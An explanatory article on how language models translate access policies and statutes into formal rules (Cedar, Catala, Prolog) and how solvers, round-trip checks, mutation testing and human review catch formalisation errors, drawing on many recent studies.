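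*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts without written requirements. It searches an application's code, comments and documentation for evidence of who should have access, and a model uses that evidence to write rules in Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA (which derives access from relationships such as ownership). The language's own validator checks the rules first. In a bookstore application, the model wrote a rule for customers with at least two years of membership but didn't check that the customer's record included the number of years. The validator rejected the rule, and the model added the check.

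The validator's error messages made these repairs possible. In a trial on 51 invalid pieces of policy code, models repaired 49 when shown the error message and none when shown three similar, valid policies instead. Across 228 public code repositories, between 99% and 100% of the models' rules were valid after repair. Between 41% and 56% of the policies developers had already written in those repositories failed validation, depending on the language.

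A valid rule can still make the wrong decision, so a model from a different developer writes test requests from the same evidence. The Cedar rules gave the expected answer in 82.0% to 86.5% of these tests. Reviewers checked a sample of 130 Cedar tests and found 93.1% of them correct. Agreement between the rules and the tests is useful evidence, but both models may misread the same comment in the same way. The tests from one model reached at most 70% of the Cedar rules. Reparo re-examines a test against the evidence only when the test disagrees with a rule, so it can remove mistaken disagreements but leave mistaken agreements in place. Because the rule-writing model has instructions to follow the code when the sources conflict, a bug in the application's access checks can become part of the new rules.

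| System | What the rules are checked against | A fault that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | A schema and a list of general faults | Finance managers paying from the office network at night |
| PACE | Lists of protected services and five fixed conditions | A block on a harmless outside address |
| CloudFix | A list of requests with the right answers | Access to a file that isn't on the list |
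| Reparo | A validator and another model's test requests | A misreading that both models share |
| AutoCedar | Floors and ceilings for each action that the requirements mention | An error in the floors or ceilings |

### A target built from approved pieces

Outside CedarBench, AutoCedar has to build its target from a requirements document, which it does before writing any rules. A model proposes the target in small pieces, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each one. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

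The model first writes the vocabulary that the rules will use. In the example of the unreleased album, band members may download tracks. In the published run, the model declared that each track belongs to an album, each album belongs to a band, and each band has a set of members, so a rule can check whether the user belongs to the album's band. If the model had instead given every user a text attribute for their role and let anyone with the role "band member" download tracks, the rule would have admitted members of any band. The reviewer has to catch a poor choice at this stage, because all later checks use the same vocabulary and cannot reveal it.

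Next, the model determines how the sentences fit together. "The producer may also download any track" could give the producer a separate way to get access, or it could narrow the existing one, so that a band member would have to be the producer as well. The word "also" suggests the first reading. The embargo, by contrast, restricts every way of downloading. If the document doesn't state whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system prompts the reviewer for an answer.

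Finally, the model translates each sentence into a short Cedar condition. Once the reviewer approves these conditions, software calculates the target without a model. Each way of getting access, combined with the restrictions that apply to it, becomes a floor. If the list of permitted cases is complete, the ceiling is all the floors joined by "or".

If the conditions in a floor contradict each other, no request can satisfy it. A solver detects this, and the software removes conditions one at a time until it has the smallest group that still conflicts. It either returns that group to the model or stops and reports it. The software also keeps a link between each condition and its sentence. If the reviewer later decides that only this album's producer may download, the model has to rewrite only the condition on who may download, and the other conditions stay approved.

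The target covers only actions that the document allows or restricts. If the document never mentions deleting tracks, Cedar denies deletions by default, but no check would catch a stray rule that permitted them.

Vatsa and colleagues point out that combining the floors already gives a rule set that passes any target AutoCedar builds itself. A model needs to search only when the target comes from elsewhere, as in CedarBench, where a workflow check may require access that no floor provides. When AutoCedar builds the target, most of the difficult work is therefore done before the repair loop starts, and the perfect score on CedarBench doesn't measure that work.

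In a second experiment, Vatsa and colleagues prepared 200 structured specifications and compiled each into a reference rule set without using a language model. A model then rewrote the specifications as prose. AutoCedar and a direct attempt by the same model, GPT-6-Luna, both started from the prose and the correct schema, and a solver tested whether their rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. The direct attempt matched the reference in 132 cases (66%) and AutoCedar in 178 (89%).

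Prose written from a structured specification is more explicit than most real documents, so Vatsa and colleagues ran a harder test using existing requirements for a course-registration system, a conference-management system and a health-records system. This time each method had to write its own schema. They derived 316 requests with expected answers from another research group's annotations. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its rules decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, but its rules decided only 109 of those correctly. Most of direct generation's errors concerned the health records, where it had used generic resources and broad actions that blurred the differences between kinds of access.

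In the test with reference rules, three of AutoCedar's 200 runs did not finish. The other 197 rule sets passed every check in their own targets, but 19 of them allowed different requests from the reference rules. The target was wrong in all 19 cases, because the reference rules would have failed its checks. In 16 cases a floor required access that the reference rules refuse, in two a ceiling excluded access that they allow, and in one the target had both faults. If the model had written the correct rules in any of the 16 cases, AutoCedar would have rejected them and told the model to loosen them.

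## Errors in the statement that a rule is checked against

A solver can prove that a rule set meets its target, but it cannot check whether the target matches what people meant. A mismatch between the target and the intended meaning is a formalisation error. These errors account for all 19 finished rule sets that AutoCedar got wrong in the comparison with reference rules.

### Exact requirements and vague ones

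In *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) describe a dilemma they call the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". A language model is unnecessary if an administrator supplies a complete formal specification, because existing tools can compile it straight into a policy. But if the administrator supplies prose, a model has to interpret it, and there is often no exact statement to check the interpretation against.

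AutoCedar confirms the point about complete specifications, since joining its floors together already gives a rule set that passes the target. The point about prose is weaker, because a target doesn't have to be complete to be useful. For the finance managers' payments, this one line can serve as a ceiling:

```
permit when { context.businessHours };
```

This line would be dangerous as a rule, because it would let anybody pay any invoice during business hours. As a ceiling, it grants no permissions and only requires that every payment the real rules allow fall within those hours. The faulty rules fail this check because they let managers pay from the corporate network at night. The ceiling would miss a rule that omits invoice approval, but its author needs to know only that payments are restricted to business hours, and can reuse the line after every rewrite of the rules for as long as the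 company keeps that restriction.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) recommends partial specifications for ordinary programs too, starting with the points where a request is most ambiguous. In a test on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, conditions that models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool missed. Such conditions fall far short of proving a program correct, but they can catch bugs without anyone writing a full specification.

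Errors in a partial target are more dangerous than gaps in it. An organisation can see from its list of ceilings which actions it has left unchecked, but a proof against a wrong ceiling is still valid, and people are likely to believe it.

### Five kinds of formalisation error

The payment rules can illustrate the main kinds:

| Error | What people meant | What the target contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
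| Missing condition | Managers can pay approved invoices in business hours | A floor for all invoices in business hours | The solver rejects correct rules |
| Wrong scope of an exception | The office network removes only the approval requirement | A ceiling that also drops the time limit for the office network | The faulty rules pass |
| Vocabulary too coarse | Nobody pays an invoice that they approved themselves | A ceiling that requires approval by anyone, because the schema records only a yes or no | A manager can approve an invoice and then pay it |
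| Target too weak | Managers can pay, and nobody else can | A ceiling without a floor | A rule set that refuses everything passes |
| Target impossible to satisfy | No payments at night, except in emergencies | A ceiling that bans all night payments and a floor for emergency ones | No rule set passes |

Omitting a condition tends to produce too much access, wherever the omission occurs. A ceiling that lacks a condition can let overly broad rules pass, while a floor that lacks one requires access that the organisation wanted to refuse.

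Exceptions are often mistranslated because a document states them far from the rule they modify. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an AWS service that translates a company's policy document into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. One document, an airline's refund policy, begins by denying refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Much later, it lists special circumstances in which they may qualify. The model translated both passages as rules without exceptions, so a passenger whom the airline had refused to board was both entitled to a refund and not entitled to one. The solver reported this case as impossible, which alerted the reviewers to the error. If the model had left out the later passage, the rules would have been consistent and the solver would not have given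 this warning.

Lahiri gives an example of a specification that is too weak. GPT-4 wrote it for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required every shared element to appear in the result.

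Impossible targets are easier to detect. If $C$ is the set of requests that a ceiling tolerates and $L$ the set that a floor guarantees, a rule set with permit set $S$ passes both only if

$$L \subseteq S \subseteq C$$

for the requests they cover. Some permit set can pass exactly when $L \subseteq C$, and a solver can check this before anyone writes a rule. A contradiction inside a single floor has the opposite effect. It makes $L$ empty, so every rule set passes that floor.

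Some sentences have no single correct translation. The airline's policy says that passengers may get a refund if their departure is at least five hours late, but it does not say whether this includes people who took the delayed flight. Statutes contain many such gaps. A formal target can encode only one reading, and a model may choose it without flagging the ambiguity.

### How often translations go wrong

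Valid syntax is poor evidence of correct meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that leading models write syntactically valid formulas in temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order of events, more than 90% of the time. Its evidence on meaning comes from a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the correct meaning in 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%.

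These figures come from one benchmark, about planning rather than access, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The review gives seven of its nine main findings its lowest grade of certainty. Newer models do much better on program specifications but still get many wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to specify the valid inputs and correct outputs for 581 programming contest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of them, and other leading models solved between 51.1% and 57.8%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve with a correct program. The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

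Human experts make these errors too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. For another 13 problems, the model's specification and the human one expressed different but defensible readings. The best of the three AI systems wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. However, the systems themselves made most of these judgements, and the researchers checked the best system's work.

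Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested how well language models preserve an access policy's meaning when translating it into English and back. A model explained an AWS policy in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The same model, in a fresh session, then rebuilt the policy from the explanation alone, and a solver compared the result with the original. They used nearly 600 policies, made by altering 41 policies from user forums. Models without a separate reasoning stage rebuilt an equivalent policy in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases. Most reasoning models did so in at least 86.4% of cases, and the best, Grok 3, did so in 93.7%. Few real requirements are as precise as an explanation written for this purpose, so the same models would probably do worse on ordinary documents.

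The experiment also compared each explanation with a second one that the model wrote for the rebuilt policy. For the reasoning models, the two explanations were 90.7% to 96.0% similar by an automatic measure of meaning. A Claude model scored well on this measure even though its rebuilt policies were often not equivalent to the originals. An administrator who compared the two explanations could easily miss that the policies differed.

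Even if an explanation can be translated back into an equivalent policy, the explanation may be wrong. A model that thinks a certain operator means "starts with" when it really means "contains" may write "starts with" in its explanation, then translate those words back into the same operator. The new policy matches the original even though the explanation is false. The models' performance on individual requests gives some reason for caution. The reasoning models correctly predicted only 59.1% to 67.9% of a policy's decisions on 20 sample requests, where guessing would have scored about 50% because half were allowed and half refused.

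### When one model writes the rule and the target

Suppose a model misinterprets the finance managers' network exemption as permission to pay at any time and writes the faulty rules $F$. If someone then asks it for a ceiling, it may well write $F$ again. The solver then proves $F \subseteq F$, which is true of any rule set and so doesn't reveal the error.

Checking a rule against a target reveals an error only where the two differ. Suppose a model reads a sentence once to write the rule and again to write the target, and misreads it one time in ten. If the two readings are independent, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. But if something in the sentence causes the misreading, both could be wrong nearly one time in ten. Using a second model for one of the readings helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes, but models with similar training may misread the same sentence.

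Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, rely on a second model's judgement instead of a formal target. Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the organisation's policy documents. Cedar's software checks the syntax and schema and looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same developer, then judges whether the rules match the documents.

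Mondl and colleagues tested the system on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. GPT-5.2 had drafted the policy for an earlier study by Hong and colleagues, who coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of the agent's work through their Cedar rules, some of which came from the earlier study's software rather than the policy text. Among runs that already had the hand-coded protection, the Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs whose prompts were designed to provoke violations.

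This is evidence that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones, but it doesn't establish that the refusals were correct. Among ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, the rules blocked between 94% and 100%, depending on the agent's tools. A rule set that refused every write would have blocked 100% of them. The two rules that fired most often concerned restating the patient and getting confirmation before a write. Those refusals may be what the policy requires, but the experiment had no list of correct decisions to compare them with.

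### Several translations of the same text

Repeating the translation with different models can expose some errors. AWS's service has three models translate each chatbot answer into logic, and a solver tests whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy.

An and colleagues tested this on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

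| | One translation | Three that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | 344 | 179 |
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong approvals as a share of approvals | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of valid answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |
| Soundness, as An and colleagues define it | 98.4% | 99.4% |

Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also nearly half of the correct ones, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only modestly. This may still suit a bank's chatbot if a person handles the remaining questions.

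All three models also work from a single translation of the policy document, so an error there affects every answer. In a small case study, a person spent several hours correcting the translation of the airline's refund policy. In 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers that the service approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. Part of that time was spent on ambiguities in the document itself, which more translations could not have settled.

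Disagreement between translations is useful because a solver can find a case on which they differ. For access rules, that case is a request such as "a finance manager pays from the office at night", and an administrator can decide whether to allow it without reading any logic. Translations that agree also need a satisfiability check because, as Sosso and colleagues point out, two specifications count as equivalent if nothing can satisfy either one, even when different mistakes made them unsatisfiable.

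### Translating back into prose

Another remedy is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original. A model doing the translation may hide an error, for example by writing a sensible rule in place of the odd one it was given. An and colleagues therefore generate the English from fixed templates such as "if ... then ...". *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses a model but first removes all comments from the formal statement, so that the model has to work from the statement itself. A second model then compares the English with the original.

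In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett also translate the English version back into logic and have a solver compare the two formal statements. If the statements differ, a model examines every stage to find where the meaning changed. The paper calls agreement "necessary but not sufficient". For example, if the first translation of the payment rules drops the time limit, an accurate English version will also lack it, and so will the second formal statement. The solver then finds the two formal statements identical, because the comparison tests only the second and third steps and the error was in the first.

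A perfect score is therefore hard to interpret. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 requirements for a dialysis machine passed the round-trip check. The translations may all have been right, or the check may have missed errors in them. The study also inserted faults to measure how many its checks would detect.

Comparing the English and the formal statement side by side may work better than a round trip. *claimcheck* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same model used both methods on hand-labelled mathematical statements. The side-by-side comparison scored 0.85 and the round trip scored 0.65, on a scale that penalises both missed errors and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a round trip is not always a reliable guide to the first translation. Its method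 checks that every clause of the original has a counterpart in the back-translation, and the reverse, which should make a missing time limit easier to notice.

### Empty statements and deliberate damage

A contradiction in a formal statement can go unnoticed even when the back-translation is accurate. Mei and Douglas are translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. A model rated the back-translation of one of their statements, about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, as faithful. A later review of the proof found that two of the statement's assumptions could not both be true, so the theorem did not apply to any case.

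A vacuity check now looks for theorems that would hold whatever their conclusion was. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tries the same proof again. If the proof still works, the theorem's assumptions most likely contradict each other. For access targets, AutoCedar's search for floors with contradictory conditions serves the same purpose.

Mei and Douglas combine a vacuity check with back-translation, direct comparison by a model and numerical tests. On 471 statements about mathematical functions, the combination accepted 105, of which five were wrong (4.8%). GPT-5.5 as the only judge accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong (15.7%). The combination also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5, so reviewers would have much more to check. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the vacuity check separately. Alone, it would not catch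 the payment ceiling with the overly broad exception, because that ceiling allows some requests and refuses others.

Testers can find a target that is too weak through mutation, which means damaging rules on purpose. The tester deletes the business-hours condition from a trusted rule set and runs the checks again. If the damaged rules still pass, the target doesn't require that condition. Lahiri describes the same idea for programs, where the tester replaces correct outputs with wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects. This method exposed the specification that an empty list could satisfy. Across the evaluation, it found five faults in specifications or their labels that human reviewers had missed.

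The tester can instead damage the target, by removing a condition or widening an exception, to test whether the reviewers or the round trip detect the change. The result depends on how closely the damage resembles real mistakes. *claimcheck* notes that researchers have few labelled examples of unfaithful translations and usually make them by damaging correct ones. If every correct example is untouched, a checker can score well by recognising edits rather than errors in meaning. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. These inputs exposed faulty specifications that the contests' official tests had passed. A model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the full set of tests caught.

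Mutation also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the target contains nothing about who approved an invoice, there is no approver condition to delete.

### Asking people about requests and results

Only people can settle what they meant, so the remaining remedies are designed to make this easier for them. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs and looks for inputs where their outputs differ. If a user asks for the elements shared by two lists, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Answering "no" rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% when they used the system. The method suits access rules well because each question is an access request that the user can allow or refuse.

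People may also notice a coarse vocabulary when they look at a concrete request. Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 people access requests with unlabelled rules from AutoCedar and from direct generation. The participants preferred AutoCedar's rules in 82 of 98 answers and criticised the directly generated rules for broad permissions and missing schema fields. However, choosing between two sets of rules is easier than spotting a fault in a single set that looks plausible.

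With AutoCedar, reviewers approve a target in small pieces instead of reading it whole. Each condition appears in plain English beside its source sentence. But this process can't reveal a requirement that is missing from the document.

A summary of what the finished rules allow doesn't depend on the target, so it can reveal a mistake that the rule and the target share. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers built PolicySummarizer for this purpose. It calculates an exact pattern that matches every resource a policy makes accessible, such as all readable files. These patterns can be unreadable, so a language model simplifies them. In one case, the model reduced more than 4,000 characters to two short patterns that together matched the same resources, one for MP3 files in one folder and one for lyrics in another.

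The tool then checks the model's work by counting. If $A$ is the set of names that match the exact pattern and $B$ the set that match the simplified one, up to a fixed length, their similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The tool shows the simplified pattern only if $J$ reaches a threshold that the user sets, and otherwise it shows the exact one. Of 546 AWS policies that allowed at least one request, 497 got a simplified pattern that matched the exact one perfectly. For 27, the two patterns had almost nothing in common. A threshold just below 1 is risky, because an error about a single confidential file among billions of possible names barely changes $J$. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers recommend requiring exactly 1 when security matters most.

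They also tested the summaries on 41 graduate students and software engineers. One policy contained several narrow permissions and a wildcard that opened every storage folder. 25 participants correctly listed what the policy allowed from its text, and all 41 did so with the summary. In another task, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 18 recognised from the text that the new version allowed nothing extra, while 39 did with the summary. Everyone saw the text first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

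A reader still has to know which folders should be open. The current summaries also cover only the resources, so they can show that somebody can read the payroll folder but not who or under what conditions.

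## Laws and benefit rules turned into code

A company can change either its written policy or its access rules when the two disagree, but a benefit office has to make its payment software follow the statute, because the statute has legal force and the software usually has none. The legal text can prevail even over an official calculation. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) cites *Bowles v. Russell*, a 2007 case in which a US court had told a man that he had 17 days to appeal when the rules allowed 14. He relied on the court's figure, and his appeal failed because it was late.

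### General rules and exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule and then qualify it, sometimes many paragraphs later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) illustrates this with section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit from selling a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph caps the exempt profit at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. Later paragraphs cancel the exemption for anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years, and give the higher cap to some widowed people who sell within two years of their spouse's death.

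Programmers tend to list the special cases first and the general case last, so a conventional program for section 121 reverses the order of the law and is hard for a lawyer to compare with it. Catala keeps the order of the statute. The programmer copies in a paragraph of the law, writes its code underneath, and marks the code `exception` if it overrides an earlier definition.

The language rests on default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception applies. If a definition has the condition $c$ and the value $v$, its result is

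$$
\begin{cases}
\text{the exception's value} & \text{if exactly one exception applies}\\
\text{a conflict error} & \text{if two or more exceptions apply}\\
v & \text{if no exception applies and } c \text{ is true}\\
\text{empty} & \text{if no exception applies and } c \text{ is false.}
\end{cases}
$$

An exception can have exceptions of its own.

Suppose a town pays a monthly heating benefit of $100 to households with an annual income below $20,000. A household with a disabled member gets $150, and one with three or more children gets $130. In slightly simplified Catala, the rules are:

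```
scope HeatingBenefit:
  definition amount under condition income < $20,000
    consequence equals $100
  exception definition amount under condition disabled_member
    consequence equals $150
  exception definition amount under condition children >= 3
    consequence equals $130
```

Five households show what can happen:

| Income | Disabled member | Three or more children | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
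| $15,000 | no | no | $100 |
| $15,000 | yes | no | $150 |
| $15,000 | yes | yes | Conflict between $150 and $130 |
| $25,000 | no | no | No rule applies |
| $25,000 | yes | no | $150 |

A solver can find both faults before anyone applies. Suppose $x$ is a household's income, $D$ means it has a disabled member, and $K$ means it has three or more children. The solver finds the conflict by checking whether $D \land K$ is satisfiable, and the gap by checking whether $x \ge 20{,}000 \land \neg D \land \neg K$ is. Both formulas are satisfiable. The town presumably meant to pay the households in the gap nothing, so it can easily close the gap by adding a general rule that the amount is $0. Catala has no built-in default for amounts, although it treats yes-or-no conditions as false unless a rule makes them true.

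The town has to decide how to resolve the conflict, and it may want to pay the higher amount or the sum of the two supplements. Cedar denies a request when one rule permits it and another forbids it, but a benefit office can't choose the lower payment just because the program has to return a result.

The last household in the table causes no error, but its result may be wrong. The exception for disabled members replaces the income limit as well as the amount, just as the network exception in the finance managers' rules removed the time limit. If the town meant the supplement only for poor households, the programmer has to repeat the income condition inside the exception. A checker can't detect that the condition is missing without a target to compare the rules against.

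Catala reports a conflict only when someone runs the program on a case that triggers it. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that explores Catala programs by concolic execution. It runs the program on one case, records the conditions that determined the path taken, and uses a solver to find a case that takes a different path. Repeating this can uncover a conflict before it arises in a real applicant's case.

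Placing the code beside the law helps lawyers read it, but they can still miss errors. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of section 121 and its code, with one comparison sign reversed, to 18 French law students who had never programmed. The students had 10 minutes to read the code and 15 to ask questions. Seven then said they could certify that the code matched the law, and only two of those seven had found the mistake. The students were unfamiliar with American tax law, so experienced tax lawyers might do better.

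### What coding French benefits revealed

Merigoux and colleagues also coded the French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. Their program agreed with the official online simulator on the cases they could compare. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it ignored a special provision for overseas territories, where the income cap does not apply to families with one child. The simulator's developers corrected the error. Merigoux and colleagues discovered it by working through every article closely enough to code it, without using a solver.

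Housing benefit is a larger system. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, put it at more than 5.5 million recipients and about €18 billion a year. Its Catala version has about 20,000 lines, including the text of the law. Monat and colleagues searched this code for dates that the law leaves ambiguous.

Two years after 29 February 2004 could mean 28 February or 1 March 2006. Java's standard date library returns the earlier date, and a common Unix tool returns the later one. The rule for widowed sellers in section 121 has this ambiguity. A French article on civil procedure specifies rounding down for deadlines, but other laws don't specify. Where the law doesn't specify, a programmer who accepts a library's default is interpreting the law, and a claimant who loses as a result could challenge that interpretation in court.

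A one-day difference in how a date is rounded can grow to a month. A calculation in the housing-benefit code adds two years to a date of birth and then moves back to the first day of that month. For someone born on 29 February 2020, the first step gives 29 February 2022, which doesn't exist and has to be rounded. Rounding up gives a final date of 1 March 2022, while rounding down to 28 February gives 1 February 2022, so the results differ by the whole of February. Adding months one at a time can also give a different date from adding them all at once. Adding one month to 31 March and then another gives 30 May or 1 June, depending on the rounding, but adding two months at once gives 31 May.

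Monat and colleagues find such cases by calculating with both kinds of rounding and checking whether any comparison could come out differently. Because SMT solvers handle date arithmetic poorly, the researchers use abstract interpretation, a method that tracks ranges and relations wide enough to cover every possible date. This method can't miss an ambiguity in the calculation it analyses. It can raise false alarms, but none occurred in this study. The automatic version found two ambiguous calculations. After the researchers extracted further calculations by hand, the analysis found 16 more, ten of which could arise only on dates before 2023.

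By default, Catala now stops with an error when a date needs rounding. The programmer has to choose a direction and should give a legal reason. For age limits in housing benefit, the researchers rounded up and tried to contact the responsible agencies for clarification. They suggest it would be better to calculate the result both ways and give the claimant the more favourable one.

### Language models as translators of law

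Coding law by hand is slow. Programmers and tax lawyers needed four two-hour sessions to code about 15% of section 121, and the French tax code has some 3,500 pages that legislators keep amending.

The Beeck Center's experiments on food assistance and Medicaid used GPT-4o. In one, the model filled in a template of eligibility rules for six states. Without the policy documents, it got every citizenship and work requirement right and every income and asset limit wrong. Unlike the limits, the citizenship and work requirements vary little between states. Giving the model the documents largely solved this problem.

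The model did worse at writing the eligibility program itself. A simple request produced code that ran unreliably and gave incorrect results. Detailed instructions made the results partly correct. When the model summarised the policy, outlined the logic and then wrote the code, the program didn't run at all. Errors at each step passed to the next, and nothing checked the intermediate results.

In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) tested models on 89 French legal provisions that experts had already translated into Catala. GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala in 2.2% of cases without examples and in 88.8% with 16 examples in its prompt. The best models trained on the existing Catala code reached 93.3%. The errors they describe include an invented end date and the omission of an exception introduced by "sauf" (except). Their other scores measure resemblance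 to the experts' code, which is a poor guide to correctness. For example, a model that wrote "up to 30 April" lost marks because the expert had written "before 1 May".

Tests with known answers are more informative. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had models work out how much tax people owed. The models either answered directly or translated the problem into Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to calculate. If the translated program failed a check, the system gave no answer. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, summarise the results:

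| Method | GPT-5: correct / wrong / no answer | o3: correct / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 76% / 24% / 0% | 56% / 44% / 0% |
| Model translates the statutes and the case | 53% / 13% / 34% | 75% / 15% / 10% |
| Model translates the case, experts have coded the statutes | 50% / 2% / 48% | 68% / 7% / 25% |

Wrong answers fell sharply when experts had coded the law, which suggests that many of the remaining errors came from translating the statutes into code. The models also saw worked examples in that version, so the expert code may not account for all of the improvement. For a tax office, an unanswered case that goes to an official is probably better than a wrong bill, but GPT-5 left almost half the cases unanswered.

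Kordjamshidi and colleagues repeated the experiment with expert-coded statutes and newer models. The solver raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of exactly correct tax amounts from 81% to 88%, and GPT-4o's from 10% to 82%. It did not help with yes-or-no questions about the law. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on these when answering directly and 87% when using Prolog.

They also suspected that the test was in some models' training data, so they changed the numbers in both the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve amounts, GPT-5's direct score fell from 98% to 73%, while its score with the solver stayed at 95%. Part of the fall may instead be due to the false amounts in the new questions, which were within about 5% of the true ones. Still, the result matters for benefits and taxes, whose rates and thresholds change regularly. A model trained on last year's figure may apply it, whereas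 a solver uses the figure in the code.

The strongest results come from Han and colleagues, whose models wrote a separate function for each cell of a tax form. When a cell's value differed from a correct sample return, the model rewrote only that cell's function. The table gives the share of unseen returns in which every evaluated cell was right:

| Model | 2024 forms, no repair | 2025 forms, no repair | 2025 forms, after repair |
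|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.2% | 52.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.4% | 17.5% | 95.0% |

When GPT-6 calculated the 2025 returns without writing a program, it got 66% right even with web search. Writing code helped, but a single bad formula can make many returns wrong. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got 91% of cells right after repair but only 35% of returns, mainly because it had miscoded the refund line.

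The test returns exercised about 73% of the branches in the code, so a perfect score left more than a quarter untested. Han and colleagues therefore had an AI coding agent compare 50 randomly chosen cells from Claude Opus 5.5's programs with reference versions. The agent proved 43 equivalent for every input and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences were the model's errors, and the seventh was an error in the reference, which gave certain widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the official instructions specify $200,000.

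These programs implement forms and their instructions, which tax officials wrote after interpreting the statutes. Sarah Lawsky, a legal scholar who helped design Catala, told Communications of the ACM that tax software "does not formalize statutes in a meaningful way". A model's success at coding forms is therefore weak evidence that it could code the statutes.

### Judgement, discretion and later rulings

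Suppose the town pays its heating benefit only to households that have made "reasonable efforts" to find a cheaper supplier. Lawyers call such a term open-textured, because its meaning depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. A programmer can represent it as a yes-or-no input called `reasonable_efforts`. A solver can then prove that no household gets the benefit unless the input is true, but an official still has to decide whether a household's efforts were reasonable. Lorenzo and colleagues note that logic can represent legal reasoning as long as people supply the values of vague terms.

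The programmer could instead define reasonable efforts as getting three quotes. That would make the whole rule checkable but change its meaning. A household in a village with two suppliers could never qualify, even though most people would consider two quotes reasonable there. Legislators often leave a term open to avoid such results.

Discretion causes a similar difficulty. If an official "may" waive the repayment of an overpaid benefit, a program can record the decision, and a solver can prove that nobody else can make it, but not that the official should have waived the debt. If the programmer replaces the decision with a fixed formula, the claimant loses the individual judgement the law provided for. Catala's designers therefore limit their aims to areas such as tax and family benefits where the law mostly describes a calculation.

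Courts can also change what a rule means without changing its words. If a court decides that foster children count towards the three children in the town's rule, the program and its target may both immediately become wrong, although the old proof remains valid. Keeping code beside the statute makes the affected lines easier to find, but somebody still has to notice the ruling. Merigoux and colleagues quote Layman Allen, who argued in 1956 for using symbolic logic in legal drafting but accepted that the filling of gaps in legislation by courts "cannot and should not be entirely eliminated".

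### The case for coding laws, and the objection

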